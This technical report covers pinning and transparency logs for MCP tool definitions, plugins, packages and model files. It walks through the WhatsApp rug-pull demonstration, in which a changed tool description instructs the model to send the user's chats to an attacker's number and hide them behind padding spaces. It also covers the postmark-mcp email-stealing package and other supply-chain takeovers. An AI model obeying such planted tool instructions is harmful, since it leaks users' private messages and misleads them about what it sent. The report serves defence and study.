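# Transparency logs and version pinning for AI tool definitions and model updates

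## What can change after a user approves an AI tool or model

Version pinning and transparency logs are methods for blocking or exposing changes to software after someone has checked it. Programmers built them for ordinary software packages and for the certificates that identify websites. Researchers and companies have since begun to apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through outside tools. An agent's tools, plugins and model files come from several suppliers, and its model often runs on another company's computers. A user typically approves each part once and then relies on it for months, during which the supplier can still change it. How far the user can still rely on that approval depends on which part changed, who changed it and whether anyone could detect the change.

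### One agent, five approvals

A programmer might run a coding agent on a laptop. The agent looks up error reports through a remote tool server and reads files through a local tool package. A plugin gives it extra commands. The agent searches the programmer's notes with a small model file from a public website and does its main reasoning with a large model that a company hosts.

Both tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the AI application, here the coding agent. It holds the conversation, exchanges text with the language model, and asks the user for consent. For each connection, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server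 is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. In the document's example, the code editor Visual Studio Code is a host, a program that reads local files is a local server, and the error-tracking company Sentry runs a remote server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main software kits for building clients and servers nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

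To connect the remote server, the programmer gives the host a web address. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each: a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema that lists the parameters the tool accepts. The model reads these definitions to decide when and how to use each tool. The programmer has therefore approved an address and the definitions as they stood that day. Security reviewer Christian Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the server's operator can return different definitions at any later time, without a software update on the user's side.

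The standard permits such changes because tool lists have good reasons to grow. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a server that supports change notices "should" send one when its list changes, and only to clients that have opened a channel for them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, so a server that stays silent breaks no firm rule. The notice also comes from the party that made the change. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code responds to a notice by fetching the new list, so the user does not need to reconnect. This keeps the list current, but the notice is not a request for the user to approve the changes.

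Setup instructions for a local tool server often consist of one line, such as `npx -y @example/mcp-server`, which makes npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, fetch a package and run it. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full, with a warning, and wait for the user to agree. This stops a web link from running a hidden command, but the user approves only the command, and the code it fetches can be anything. The example command names no version, so npm chooses one, and `-y` tells npm not to ask before installing. Anyone who can publish under that package name decides what the next version contains.

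A plugin bundles several additions to an agent. In Claude Code, a user picks plugins from a marketplace, a catalog that someone maintains, and sees a list of the commands, tool servers and other components that the plugin will install. Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's own privileges. Both the plugin's developer and the owner of the catalog that points to its files can change the plugin later. A setting controls automatic updates, which are on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. When they are on, Claude Code checks for new versions within about ten minutes of the start of a session and loads them at the next launch, or sooner if the user reloads. A plugin can also include MCP servers, which start when the user enables the plugin, so a single approval may also let in a remote server or an npm package.

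The model file comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models under names of the form author/model. Hugging Face's software fetches the latest version from the project's main branch unless the programmer asks for another, according to its *Download files from the Hub*. A programmer who wrote only the name into a script has therefore, in effect, approved whatever the account's owner puts there. The owner can also change, because a stranger may be able to register the name of an abandoned account. For this reason, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded that a model's name alone is not enough reason to trust it. A copy already on the laptop doesn't change until a script downloads the model again.

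With the hosted model, the programmer has approved a company and a model name. The model stays on the company's machines, where the company can replace it with another under the same name, add instructions that users do not see, or alter the software that runs it, and the programmer receives only the answers.

### The layers that can change

The five approvals cover six layers, which differ most in whether the user ever holds a copy. A user with a copy can compare it with an earlier one, but a user with only a connection can compare little besides what the connection returns.

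| Layer | Who can change it | Can the user's machine inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The remote server's operator, or the local package's publisher | Yes, the client receives the full text |
| Server code | The same people | Only if the server runs locally |
| Dependencies (other packages that the server code uses) | The publisher of each one | Only if the server runs locally |
| Plugin repository | The plugin's author; the catalog's owner can also point to different files | Yes, after download |
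| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | The model's publisher, or the company that hosts it | Only for a downloaded model |
| Serving software (the programs and settings that run the weights) | Whoever runs the model | Only if the user runs the model |

The layers can change independently. For example, the operator of the remote error-report server can rewrite a tool's code without changing any definitions, so that the tool also copies each query to a third party. Checking the definitions would not detect this change.

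Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP, that the input schema in a tool's definition can also contain a description of each parameter, and that the model reads these too. A check that covers only the main description would miss instructions that an attacker put in the parameter descriptions.

Even if a user fixes the version of a tool server, the packages it depends on can change. Most projects accept a range of versions for each package. In an example from Flavio Copes' *The package-lock.json guide*, a project that accepts compatible releases of the web framework Fastify from 5.6.0 upward might receive 5.7.0 or 5.8.1 at a later installation. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version, the address it came from and a fingerprint of its contents, both for Fastify and for every package Fastify depends on. However, lock files belong to projects,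 and a user who starts a tool server with a one-line command may not have one. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm has since version 12 ignored lock files that publishers ship inside packages, so publishers who need fixed dependencies have to bundle them with the package.

### Hashes, signatures, pins and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file or a text. Suppose a tool's entire description is the word "hello". SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns that word into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. If the operator changes the description to "Hello", with a capital, the string begins 185f8db3. Changing any character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash doesn't show whether a change is harmful, because correcting a spelling mistake alters it as thoroughly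 as adding a malicious instruction does.

A pin is a recorded version or hash that the client must match before it uses the item. If the programmer's client has recorded the hash beginning 2cf24dba, it can refuse the tool as soon as "Hello" arrives. A pin to a hash is stronger than a pin to a version number because the client can recalculate the hash itself. With a version number, the client depends on the registry, the service that distributes the package, to always supply the same file under that number. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, users can pin model files to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A branch moves with each update and a project's owner can move a tag, but a commit hash identifies one fixed state of the project. SC Media reported the researchers' advice to pin models to a commit hash, so that a program keeps fetching the trusted version even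 after the name passes to someone else.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The publisher signs the hash of "hello" with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. A valid signature shows who vouched for the current version but, unlike a matching pin, doesn't show that nothing has changed since the user recorded it, because the publisher can sign "Hello" tomorrow just as validly. Signatures suit software that has to change, since a user can accept new versions from the same publisher without recording each one. MCP requires neither pins nor signatures. Shen and colleagues observe that the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content, and that users in effect trust a web address or a location on their own disk.

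A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without leaving evidence that others can check. Because anyone can read the entries, a publisher can search the log for releases under its name that it never made.

### Four threats

A tool's author, or someone who buys the tool, may wait until many people rely on it and then make it harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull. Signatures do not protect against this, because the rightful owner of the key signs the harmful version. Pinning keeps users on the old version until they choose to update, which they must sometimes do to get security fixes. Protection then depends on somebody reading what changed.

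A thief may steal a publisher's signing key or account. The user's machine cannot distinguish a release signed with the stolen key from a genuine one. The publisher is still honest, however, and would object if it learned of the release. A public record of every release gives the publisher a way to learn of it.

The registry or host may instead substitute a file, because its staff are dishonest or an intruder controls its systems. Signatures protect well against this if the attacker lacks the publisher's key and the user obtained the public key from another source. A hash pin also works for anyone who recorded the hash before the substitution. But if a new user gets both the file and its hash from the compromised registry, the two will match, and the lock file will pin the wrong file.

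A server or registry can show a harmful version of a tool to a single person or company and the normal version to everyone else. This is the hardest attack to notice, because outside researchers who examine the tool find nothing wrong. If the victim had used the tool before, their own pin may expose the switch. Otherwise, it can be found only by comparing what the victim and other people received. MCP makes this comparison harder because its specification lets a server's tool list depend on the caller's authorization, though it forbids the list to vary from one connection to the next. A junior employee may see fewer tools than an administrator, for instance, so a difference between two users' lists may come from an attack or from ordinary permission settings.

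### Prevented, detectable, detected

Suppose the "hello" tool's description changes to a harmful one. If the client compares hashes and refuses the new text before the model reads it, the pin has prevented the change from reaching the model. If the client accepts the text but a public log records it, the change is detectable because anyone who checks the log can find it. The change is detected only when somebody reads that entry, recognizes it as wrong and acts, for example by warning users or withdrawing the release.

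Even if a transparency log works perfectly, a change it records can go unnoticed because nobody reads the log. Someone who does read it may not recognize an unauthorized version, because the entry looks normal and often only the publisher knows that no new version was due. Some changes are not detectable at all. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) note in *ChainWatch*, a proposal for spotting attacks that unfold over several tool calls, that MCP gives clients no built-in way to notice a changed definition and does not require a record of an agent's calls. Unless the host or the user keeps a copy, the old definition may be lost.

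Results also differ between users. A user with automatic updates may run a harmful release within an hour, while a user with a strict pin may never receive it, and the publisher may learn of it only days later. The analysis of each of the ten cases below therefore covers which layer changed, which threat was involved, and whether each mechanism would have prevented the change, made it detectable or led to its detection, by whom and how soon.

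## An approved tool whose description changes: the WhatsApp demonstration

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates that a tool offering a random fact each day can make an agent leak its user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, built the malicious server themselves and report no victims. The attack is a rug pull, meaning that the tool's definition changes after the user has approved it.

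### How the attack works

The agent in the experiment runs in an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor and connects to two tool servers. One, whatsapp-mcp, is legitimate and lets the agent read and send WhatsApp messages. The attacker controls the other, which offers a single tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. At installation, the tool's description is "Get a random fact of the day", and it does return a fact, so the user approves it.

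The second time the server starts, it keeps the tool's name but changes its description to include instructions for the model. Under these instructions, whenever the model sends a WhatsApp message, it must change the recipient to a certain phone number, supposedly a "proxy", and add the user's recent chats to the message. According to the description, the system will crash if the model disobeys, and the user does not need to know.

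Later, the user asks the agent to send "Hi" to a friend. The model reads the definitions from all connected servers together, so the fact tool's description can change how it uses the WhatsApp tool. The agent sends "Hi" and the chat history to the attacker's number. It never calls the fact tool, so running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped.

Cursor and Claude Desktop ask the user to confirm the message, but the dialog shows a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the text appears to be just "Hi". The malicious description contained an instruction for the model to put a long run of spaces before the stolen chats, which pushes the chats off the right edge of the box. Cursor's dialog hides the scroll bar, so the user has little reason to look further.

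Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and when the agent listed the chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder to make work, but pinning tool definitions would not stop it because no definition changes.

### What the protocol requires of clients

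An MCP client requests the tool definitions with a `tools/list` message and runs a tool with a `tools/call` message. If the list changes later, the server can send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` notice, after which the client requests the list again. The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed or include the old text, so a client can find out what changed only if it kept a copy of the old list. The WhatsApp attack didn't depend on this notice, since a client normally requests the tools again after a server restarts.

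The newest version of the Model Context Protocol specification, dated July 28, 2026, requires every tool list to include a value called `ttlMs`, according to the protocol's changelog. This is how long, in milliseconds, the client can treat the list as fresh. The server's operator chooses the value, and the specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes.

The specification says that clients "must" distrust a tool's annotations (hints such as "this tool only reads data") unless the server is trusted. It also says that they "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show a tool's inputs before sending them, and log tool use. None of these rules requires a client to store the definition that the user approved, compare it with later ones, or ask again when they differ. In the demonstration, the application did show the inputs, but the long run of spaces defeated that precaution.

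Client makers can do more than the specification requires, but in 2025 most seemed not to. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, reports that clients typically don't verify a tool's full definition again after the user approves it. Invariant Labs reported in April 2025 that clients did not notify users when a description changed. Claude Code's handling of change notices fits this pattern. Products change quickly, however, so these 2025 reports may no longer hold for every client.

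### Approval tied to a name: the Cursor flaw

Cursor had a related weakness. Tenable, a security company, explains that Cursor tied a user's approval of a tool server to the server's name rather than to the contents of its entry in the configuration file. That file can be part of a project that several programmers share. An attacker who could edit the project could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command that starts the server with a malicious one. Cursor ran the new command whenever the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

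Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) described the flaw for the security company Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*, published on August 5, 2025. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), Cursor now asks for approval every time an entry in the file changes. Tenable reports that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

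This fix would not stop the WhatsApp attack. Cursor's file records how to start or reach the fact server, and those details stay the same when the server returns a new description. A client can notice the switch only if it also checks the descriptions the server sends.

### How to pin a tool definition

A client can pin definitions without any help from the server:

1. Collect each tool's name, description and input schema from the server's response to `tools/list`.
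2. Write them in canonical form, a fixed layout that is the same for identical content.
3. Calculate the hash of that text.
4. When the user approves the tool, store the hash together with the server's identity and, ideally, the full text.
5. Repeat the first three steps at every later listing, and compare the new hash with the stored one before the model reads anything.
6. If the hashes match, pass the definition to the model. Otherwise, block the tool or show the user the old and new texts and ask again.

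The canonical form is necessary because MCP messages use JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of keys and values. The order of the keys has no meaning in JSON, so a server can return the fact tool's definition like this one day:

`{"name": "get_fact_of_the_day", "description": "Get a random fact of the day.", "inputSchema": {"type": "object"}}`

and like this the next:

`{"inputSchema": {"type": "object"}, "name": "get_fact_of_the_day", "description": "Get a random fact of the day."}`

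The tool is the same, but the two texts have different hashes, and a client that hashed them as they arrived would raise a false alarm. If the client first sorts the keys alphabetically and removes the optional spaces between them, both become:

`{"description":"Get a random fact of the day.","inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"get_fact_of_the_day"}`

The hashes now match. In the WhatsApp attack, switching the description would change this text and therefore its hash, so the client would withhold the tool before the model could read the new instructions.

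Descriptions must be processed the same way before their hashes are compared. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, checked 18,543 stored security verdicts against the server descriptions in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. The check flagged 781 as out of date, but 34 of these were false alarms because the scanner had stripped surrounding spaces before hashing the descriptions and Bharti's check had not.

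The choice of fields to pin also matters. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, the programmer jkelly-dev1 tested 20 ways of pinning a definition against eight harmful changes, which a pin should catch, and three harmless ones, which it should ignore.

| What the client hashes | Harmful changes caught (of 8) | False alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description, with the text cleaned up | 1 | 0 |
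| Whole definition, exactly as it arrived | 7 | 3 |
| Whole definition, with keys sorted and internal references resolved | 7 | 1 |
| The same, with the text cleaned up | 6 | 0 |

Cleaning up the text by removing invisible characters and extra spaces prevents a false alarm when a developer adds a space, but it also hides an attack that uses invisible characters to make a description look different to a person than to the model. Sorting the keys and resolving references does not have this drawback.

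The numbers depend on which 11 changes the author chose, so they do not predict how often a pin would catch a real attack, but they do show that pinning only the name, description and input schema is not enough. Definitions also have a display title, annotations and an output schema, among other fields, and the safest pin covers everything the server sends. Every policy missed one harmful change, in which the attacker edited a document on another website that the tool's schema pointed to, without altering the definition.

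The author also tested whether the changes affected two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Most did not, so the main risk was that they would mislead the person who approves the tool. A user can't count on the model to reject a suspicious definition, because the two models responded differently to a schema with a new parameter whose default value was an outside address. Claude refused to use the tool in all six trials, while GPT called it in all six but left the new parameter empty.

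The identity a client stores for a server must not come from the server itself. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server reported the same name as an approved one and copied its tool definition exactly. A client that stored pins under that name accepted the impostor, but a client that stored them under the command used to start each server did not.

### Scanners and proxies

Four days after its WhatsApp post, Invariant Labs released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for malicious instructions in tool definitions and for rug pulls. Other developers have since published similar tools. mcpseal keeps approved definitions in a local lock file and can display the old and new descriptions of a changed tool. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* pins tool schemas before a company deploys an agent and compares them while the agent runs. It also flags any tool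 that has no pin, which matters because an attacker can add a new tool instead of changing an old one.

A proxy sits between the client and the server, so it can enforce pins even if the client can't. Remote MCP Adapter's *Tool Definition Pinning* describes a proxy that records the first tool list of each session and detects later changes. Its developer tested it with a server that could rewrite its descriptions on command. But the WhatsApp server changes its description when it restarts. If the restart also begins a new session, the proxy would record the harmful description as approved. A pin has to be saved across restarts to catch this attack.

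The time between checks affects how soon a client detects a change to a pinned definition. jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a definition after the user had approved it and set its expiry time to five minutes. A client that followed this expiry time detected the change after five minutes, and one that never waited more than a minute detected it after one. Until then, the model still saw the approved description, so the new text could not affect it. However, the server's operator could already have changed what the tool did, and also controlled how long the client would wait before checking. The standard software kit that the project used limits this wait to 24 hours.

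### How often honest tools change

Honest developers also rewrite descriptions, and their edits set off the same alarm as an attack. In a typical case from trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a programmer updates a server from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, which rewords three descriptions, and an alarm goes off for each. trackr.live recommends handling alarms that coincide with a version update separately, without suppressing them.

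Several studies measure how often such changes happen, though none ran pins on users' machines and counted the alarms. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing tools, compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. A strict pin would therefore have raised at least one alarm for about a third of the tools if a user had followed the updates from the first version to the latest.

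Other figures describe registry entries, which contain a short summary of each server but not the tool definitions that the model reads. In Bharti's data, 3.3% of these summaries changed within 30 days. Looking at changes to any part of an entry, three-quarters of servers had none in 89 days, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. If tool definitions follow the same pattern, most users would rarely see an alarm, but users of a few busy servers would see many.

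### What a matching hash does not prove

A pin only detects changes to the description the user first approved. If the fact tool's first description had contained the malicious instructions, the client would have stored its hash and accepted it from then on. Security specialists call this trust on first use. It works against the WhatsApp attack because the tool's first description was harmless, but someone still has to read that description before approving it.

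When alerted to a changed description, a user who has approved ten harmless rewordings in a row may approve the eleventh without reading it. Showing the exact difference between the old and new texts should help in cases like the WhatsApp tool, whose one-line description grew into several paragraphs about phone numbers. A subtler change to a long description would be easier to miss. A company could have one person review changes for everyone, but that person's mistake would then affect every employee.

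A tool list can legitimately depend on the caller's permissions, so a company that stored one hash for the whole list would get an alarm whenever someone with different permissions connected. Pinning each tool separately avoids this, because the client can ignore missing tools and flag only new or changed ones. But if the server returns a different description of the same tool to one user, a pin can't show whether the difference is harmless, such as a mention of the user's department, or part of an attack on that user. Invariant Labs notes that its malicious server could have activated only for a chosen group of users or for a short time.

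A pin also doesn't detect changes to the code behind the description. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of the official server for GitHub, the code-hosting website. When a request to create a code repository gives only its name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The definition changed too, so a pin would have raised an alarm. But the study also found other pairs of releases that had the same definition and handled an identical call differently.

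Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often this happens. They installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and sent them the same test inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools began to give different answers although their versions had not changed. Such changes need not be malicious, since a tool may rely on other packages or an outside service that changes.

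The researchers propose recording a tool's answers to a set of test inputs at approval, then repeating some of those tests, chosen in secret, before the agent uses the tool. In an experiment with an agent, they replaced tools with versions that had the same description but returned altered data. The altered data affected 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The check misses changed behavior that the test inputs never trigger, and it can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the user's data to someone else.

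### Whether anyone has used this attack

The 2026 studies of changing MCP tools report no confirmed case in which an attacker altered an approved tool's description to harm real users. Some papers suggest otherwise. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the WhatsApp demonstration a "real-world example" and describes whatsapp-mcp as malicious, but whatsapp-mcp was the legitimate server in the experiment.

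Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. This is good evidence that crude versions of the attack are rare in published code, but weaker evidence about rug pulls. The scanner could extract tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories, it looked for known patterns, and a remote server can return a description that isn't in its published code.

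Kraishan also looked for changes over time and found that, of 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so if an operator had changed one for a few days and then changed it back, the registry would have no record of it.

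Security companies usually give postmark-mcp as their example of a real MCP rug pull. This npm package began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider in September 2025. The harmful change was in its code, so pinning the tool's description would not have caught it.

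## A package that turned malicious and pins that drifted: postmark-mcp and Corelight's test

Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as invoices and password resets. Its MCP server lets an agent send email through a company's Postmark account. In September 2025 the server's code was on GitHub, but Postmark had never published it on npm. An npm user called phanpak copied the code and published it there under the same name, postmark-mcp. The copy worked normally for two days. Then its publisher added one line that sent copies of users' emails to an outside address.

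### Ten days on npm

The Hacker News dates the first upload to September 15, 2025, and the first harmful version, 1.0.16, to September 17. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) also dates the last known version, 1.0.18, to September 17 and reports that the package was gone from npm by September 25. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, says the publisher deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26.

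Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, a line that put an address at giftshop.club in the blind-copy field. The line was in the tool's handler, the code that runs on the user's machine when the model calls the tool. The tool's definition lists the inputs the model can fill in, such as the recipient, subject and text, and has no field for blind copies. The handler added the extra recipient after it received the call, so a user who read every confirmation prompt would have seen nothing wrong. The success message it then returned included only the intended recipient and the subject.

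The server also reported a version number to clients, but the code of release 1.0.18 still set it to 1.0.0. A client that relied on this number would not have detected the new release.

In the code that Snyk printed, only the `sendEmail` tool has the added line that blind-copies emails, although most reports say that the package copied every email. A second tool, which sends emails based on templates, lacks it. The stolen emails left a trace because they went through the victim's own Postmark account, so Snyk and Koi advised users to search their email logs for blind copies to giftshop.club.

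### How many victims, and how much trust

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the publisher. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 was a separate organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents these numbers as guesses, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. The package was on npm for about ten days, so Koi's "weekly" figure covers most of them. The total includes the clean versions, and npm counts every download, including repeat installations and automatic copies by mirrors and security scanners. A package with more than a dozen versions in two days can collect many such downloads without having many users. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan of the package's registry entry, lists no other npm packages that depended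 on it, so it probably reached only people who installed it by name. Koi, Snyk and Postmark did not identify any victims, and 300 organizations looks more like an upper limit than a middle estimate.

Koi's account of how the publisher won users' trust has a similar problem. The 15 versions that Koi says worked flawlessly all came out within two days, which is too little time for a package to earn much trust through use. Yet Koi says the tool became part of developers' daily routine over those versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark also says the attacker built trust over 15 versions. Users more likely trusted the Postmark name, and perhaps the publisher's GitHub profile, which Koi found full of legitimate projects.

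This affects which defenses could have worked. Users have little reason to suspect the next release of a tool that has behaved well for years. But the fake Postmark package was new, and according to ReversingLabs' scan, it declared no source code repository. Users could also have checked Postmark's documentation, which did not list it.

### Earlier takeovers: event-stream and xz

Attackers in two earlier cases did gain control of projects that users already trusted. event-stream was a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and in 2018 he gave the publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. In September the volunteer released version 3.3.6, which depended on a small new package, flatmap-stream. flatmap-stream was harmless until October 5, when a new version added code to steal from users of the Copay bitcoin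 wallet. Developers discovered the malicious code in late November.

event-stream itself did not change in October. A project that had pinned event-stream to 3.3.6 could still have received the harmful flatmap-stream at its next installation, whereas a lock file written in September would have kept the harmless one.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a long social engineering campaign that won the trust of the tools' maintainer. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, contributed useful work for about two years and became a co-maintainer. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor aimed at the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft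 software engineer, found it about five weeks after the first harmful release, while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Most stable Linux distributions were unaffected because they still shipped older versions.

As in any rug pull, signatures would not have helped in either case.

### Which pin would have stopped postmark-mcp

In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi recommends adding a version after the package name in the command that starts a tool server, as in `npx -y postmark-mcp@1.0.15`. The table compares this with other precautions a user could have taken before September 17.

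| Precaution | What the agent would have run afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (`npx -y postmark-mcp`) | The harmful release, once npm fetched the newest version |
| A hash of the tool definitions | The same harmful release, with a matching hash |
| The version pin `postmark-mcp@1.0.15` | Clean server code, but its dependencies could still change |
| A lock file with hashes, written at 1.0.15 | Clean server code and the same dependencies |

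Hashing tool definitions would have caught the WhatsApp attack but not this one, because the postmark-mcp publisher did not change its definitions. Pinning the version would have protected only people who installed the package in its first two days. The malicious releases were the newest available for up to eight days. A user who pinned the current version on September 20 would have pinned the malware and kept running it at every start, even after the package disappeared from npm.

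A pin does make it easier for users to find out afterwards whether they were affected. The OSV entry lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, and a user with a lock file can look up which version they had. Someone who used the bare command may not know which version ran on a given day.

### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

A version pin covers less than many users assume, because a pinned server's dependencies can still change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test by James Lagermann in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. He examined an administrator's workstation where coding assistants started several MCP servers, each pinned to an exact release or code commit. In five weeks, one of these servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages,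 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens, and the MCP software kit itself.

The changes matter because a malicious dependency would have had the same access as the servers. In one week, the servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall and its SIEM, the system that collects security alerts. Zorz doesn't mention any malicious package among the 23, so the study measured exposure to an attack rather than an actual attack.

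The assistants started the servers with uvx, which downloads and runs a Python package with a single command, as npx does for JavaScript. One server started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, a folder of packages that uvx had already assembled. But uvx had stored 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days, and each build could select new dependencies.

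The more often a machine rebuilds its environment, the more likely it is to pick up a short-lived malicious release. Zorz notes that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours. Suppose one of the server's dependencies is hijacked for six hours and a machine rebuilds its environment at a random time every 48 hours. The chance that the rebuild falls within those six hours is 6/48, or one in eight. If a company has ten such machines that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%.

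Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The risk differs between these cases, since a company that keeps using one image keeps the same dependencies until its next build. The 35 servers weren't a random sample. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with the problem, but did not say how many he had talked to.

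### Why a version pin leaves dependencies loose

Like most packages, postmark-mcp declared its five dependencies as ranges. Its range for the MCP SDK was `^1.12.1`, which in npm allows any version from 1.12.1 up to but not including 2.0.0. Pinning `postmark-mcp@1.0.15` would have kept the server's own code the same, but npm would still have chosen the newest SDK version in that range on each fresh install. Each of the five dependencies could also have had dependencies of its own declared as ranges.

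A lock file closes this gap only if the installer uses it. In Corelight's test, one community server had a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the package's declared version ranges instead. About 60 packages could therefore change at every rebuild.

Even a complete list of pinned versions leaves a smaller gap. Schütze (2026), writing for Astral, which makes uvx, points out in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* that PyPI, the main registry for Python, lets a publisher add files to a release for up to 14 days. A release can contain several files for different kinds of computers, and an installer chooses the one that fits best. An attacker with the publisher's password could add a harmful file to an existing release, and some users who had pinned that version number would receive it. A lock file that already holds the genuine files' hashes prevents this, even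 if an attacker controls PyPI itself.

Pinning only the packages that a project names directly can increase its risk of receiving a malicious update. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months with and without such pins. Pinning increased the risk for projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the data. The paper attributes this to the way npm tries to share one copy of a package among all the packages that need it. When a project pins an old version and another package needs a newer one, npm can install both, and the extra copies may have unpinned dependencies of their own.

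This result applies to pins in a project's list of direct dependencies, not to lock files, which fix the version of every dependency, including indirect ones. The same study suggests that publishers could do more than users to limit the spread of malicious updates. In its simulation, the average spread fell by nearly 30% when 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their complete set of pinned versions to users.

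An attacker can use a loose dependency deliberately. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep that used a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. A script in the skill names a Python package without a version. When someone reviews the skill, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. Later the author publishes a harmful version, and the script fetches it the next time it runs, although no file in the skill has changed. A lock file would prevent this, but a malicious author has no reason to supply one, so the reviewer has to insist on it.

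### Frozen servers and old code

Corelight also tested a fix on five servers. The team pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed copy directly without uvx, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started the servers 457 times, and each time the list of installed packages matched the one from installation day.

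The perfect match is unsurprising, since the servers no longer had a reason to download anything, but it does confirm that no overlooked update mechanism replaced a package. The team compared lists of packages, so the check wouldn't have shown whether someone had edited a file on the workstation.

A frozen server doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes its lock file. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. Some of these were important for security, though an old package isn't necessarily vulnerable. Lagermann recommends following the update advice of each server's maintainers. For the servers he maintains, he reviews the packages for known vulnerabilities every night and updates affected ones the next morning.

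Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that serious flaws in these servers go unpatched. Neither pinning nor automatic updates can fix these flaws because the servers have no maintainer, so the user has to find a replacement.

### Waiting for a week or patching at once

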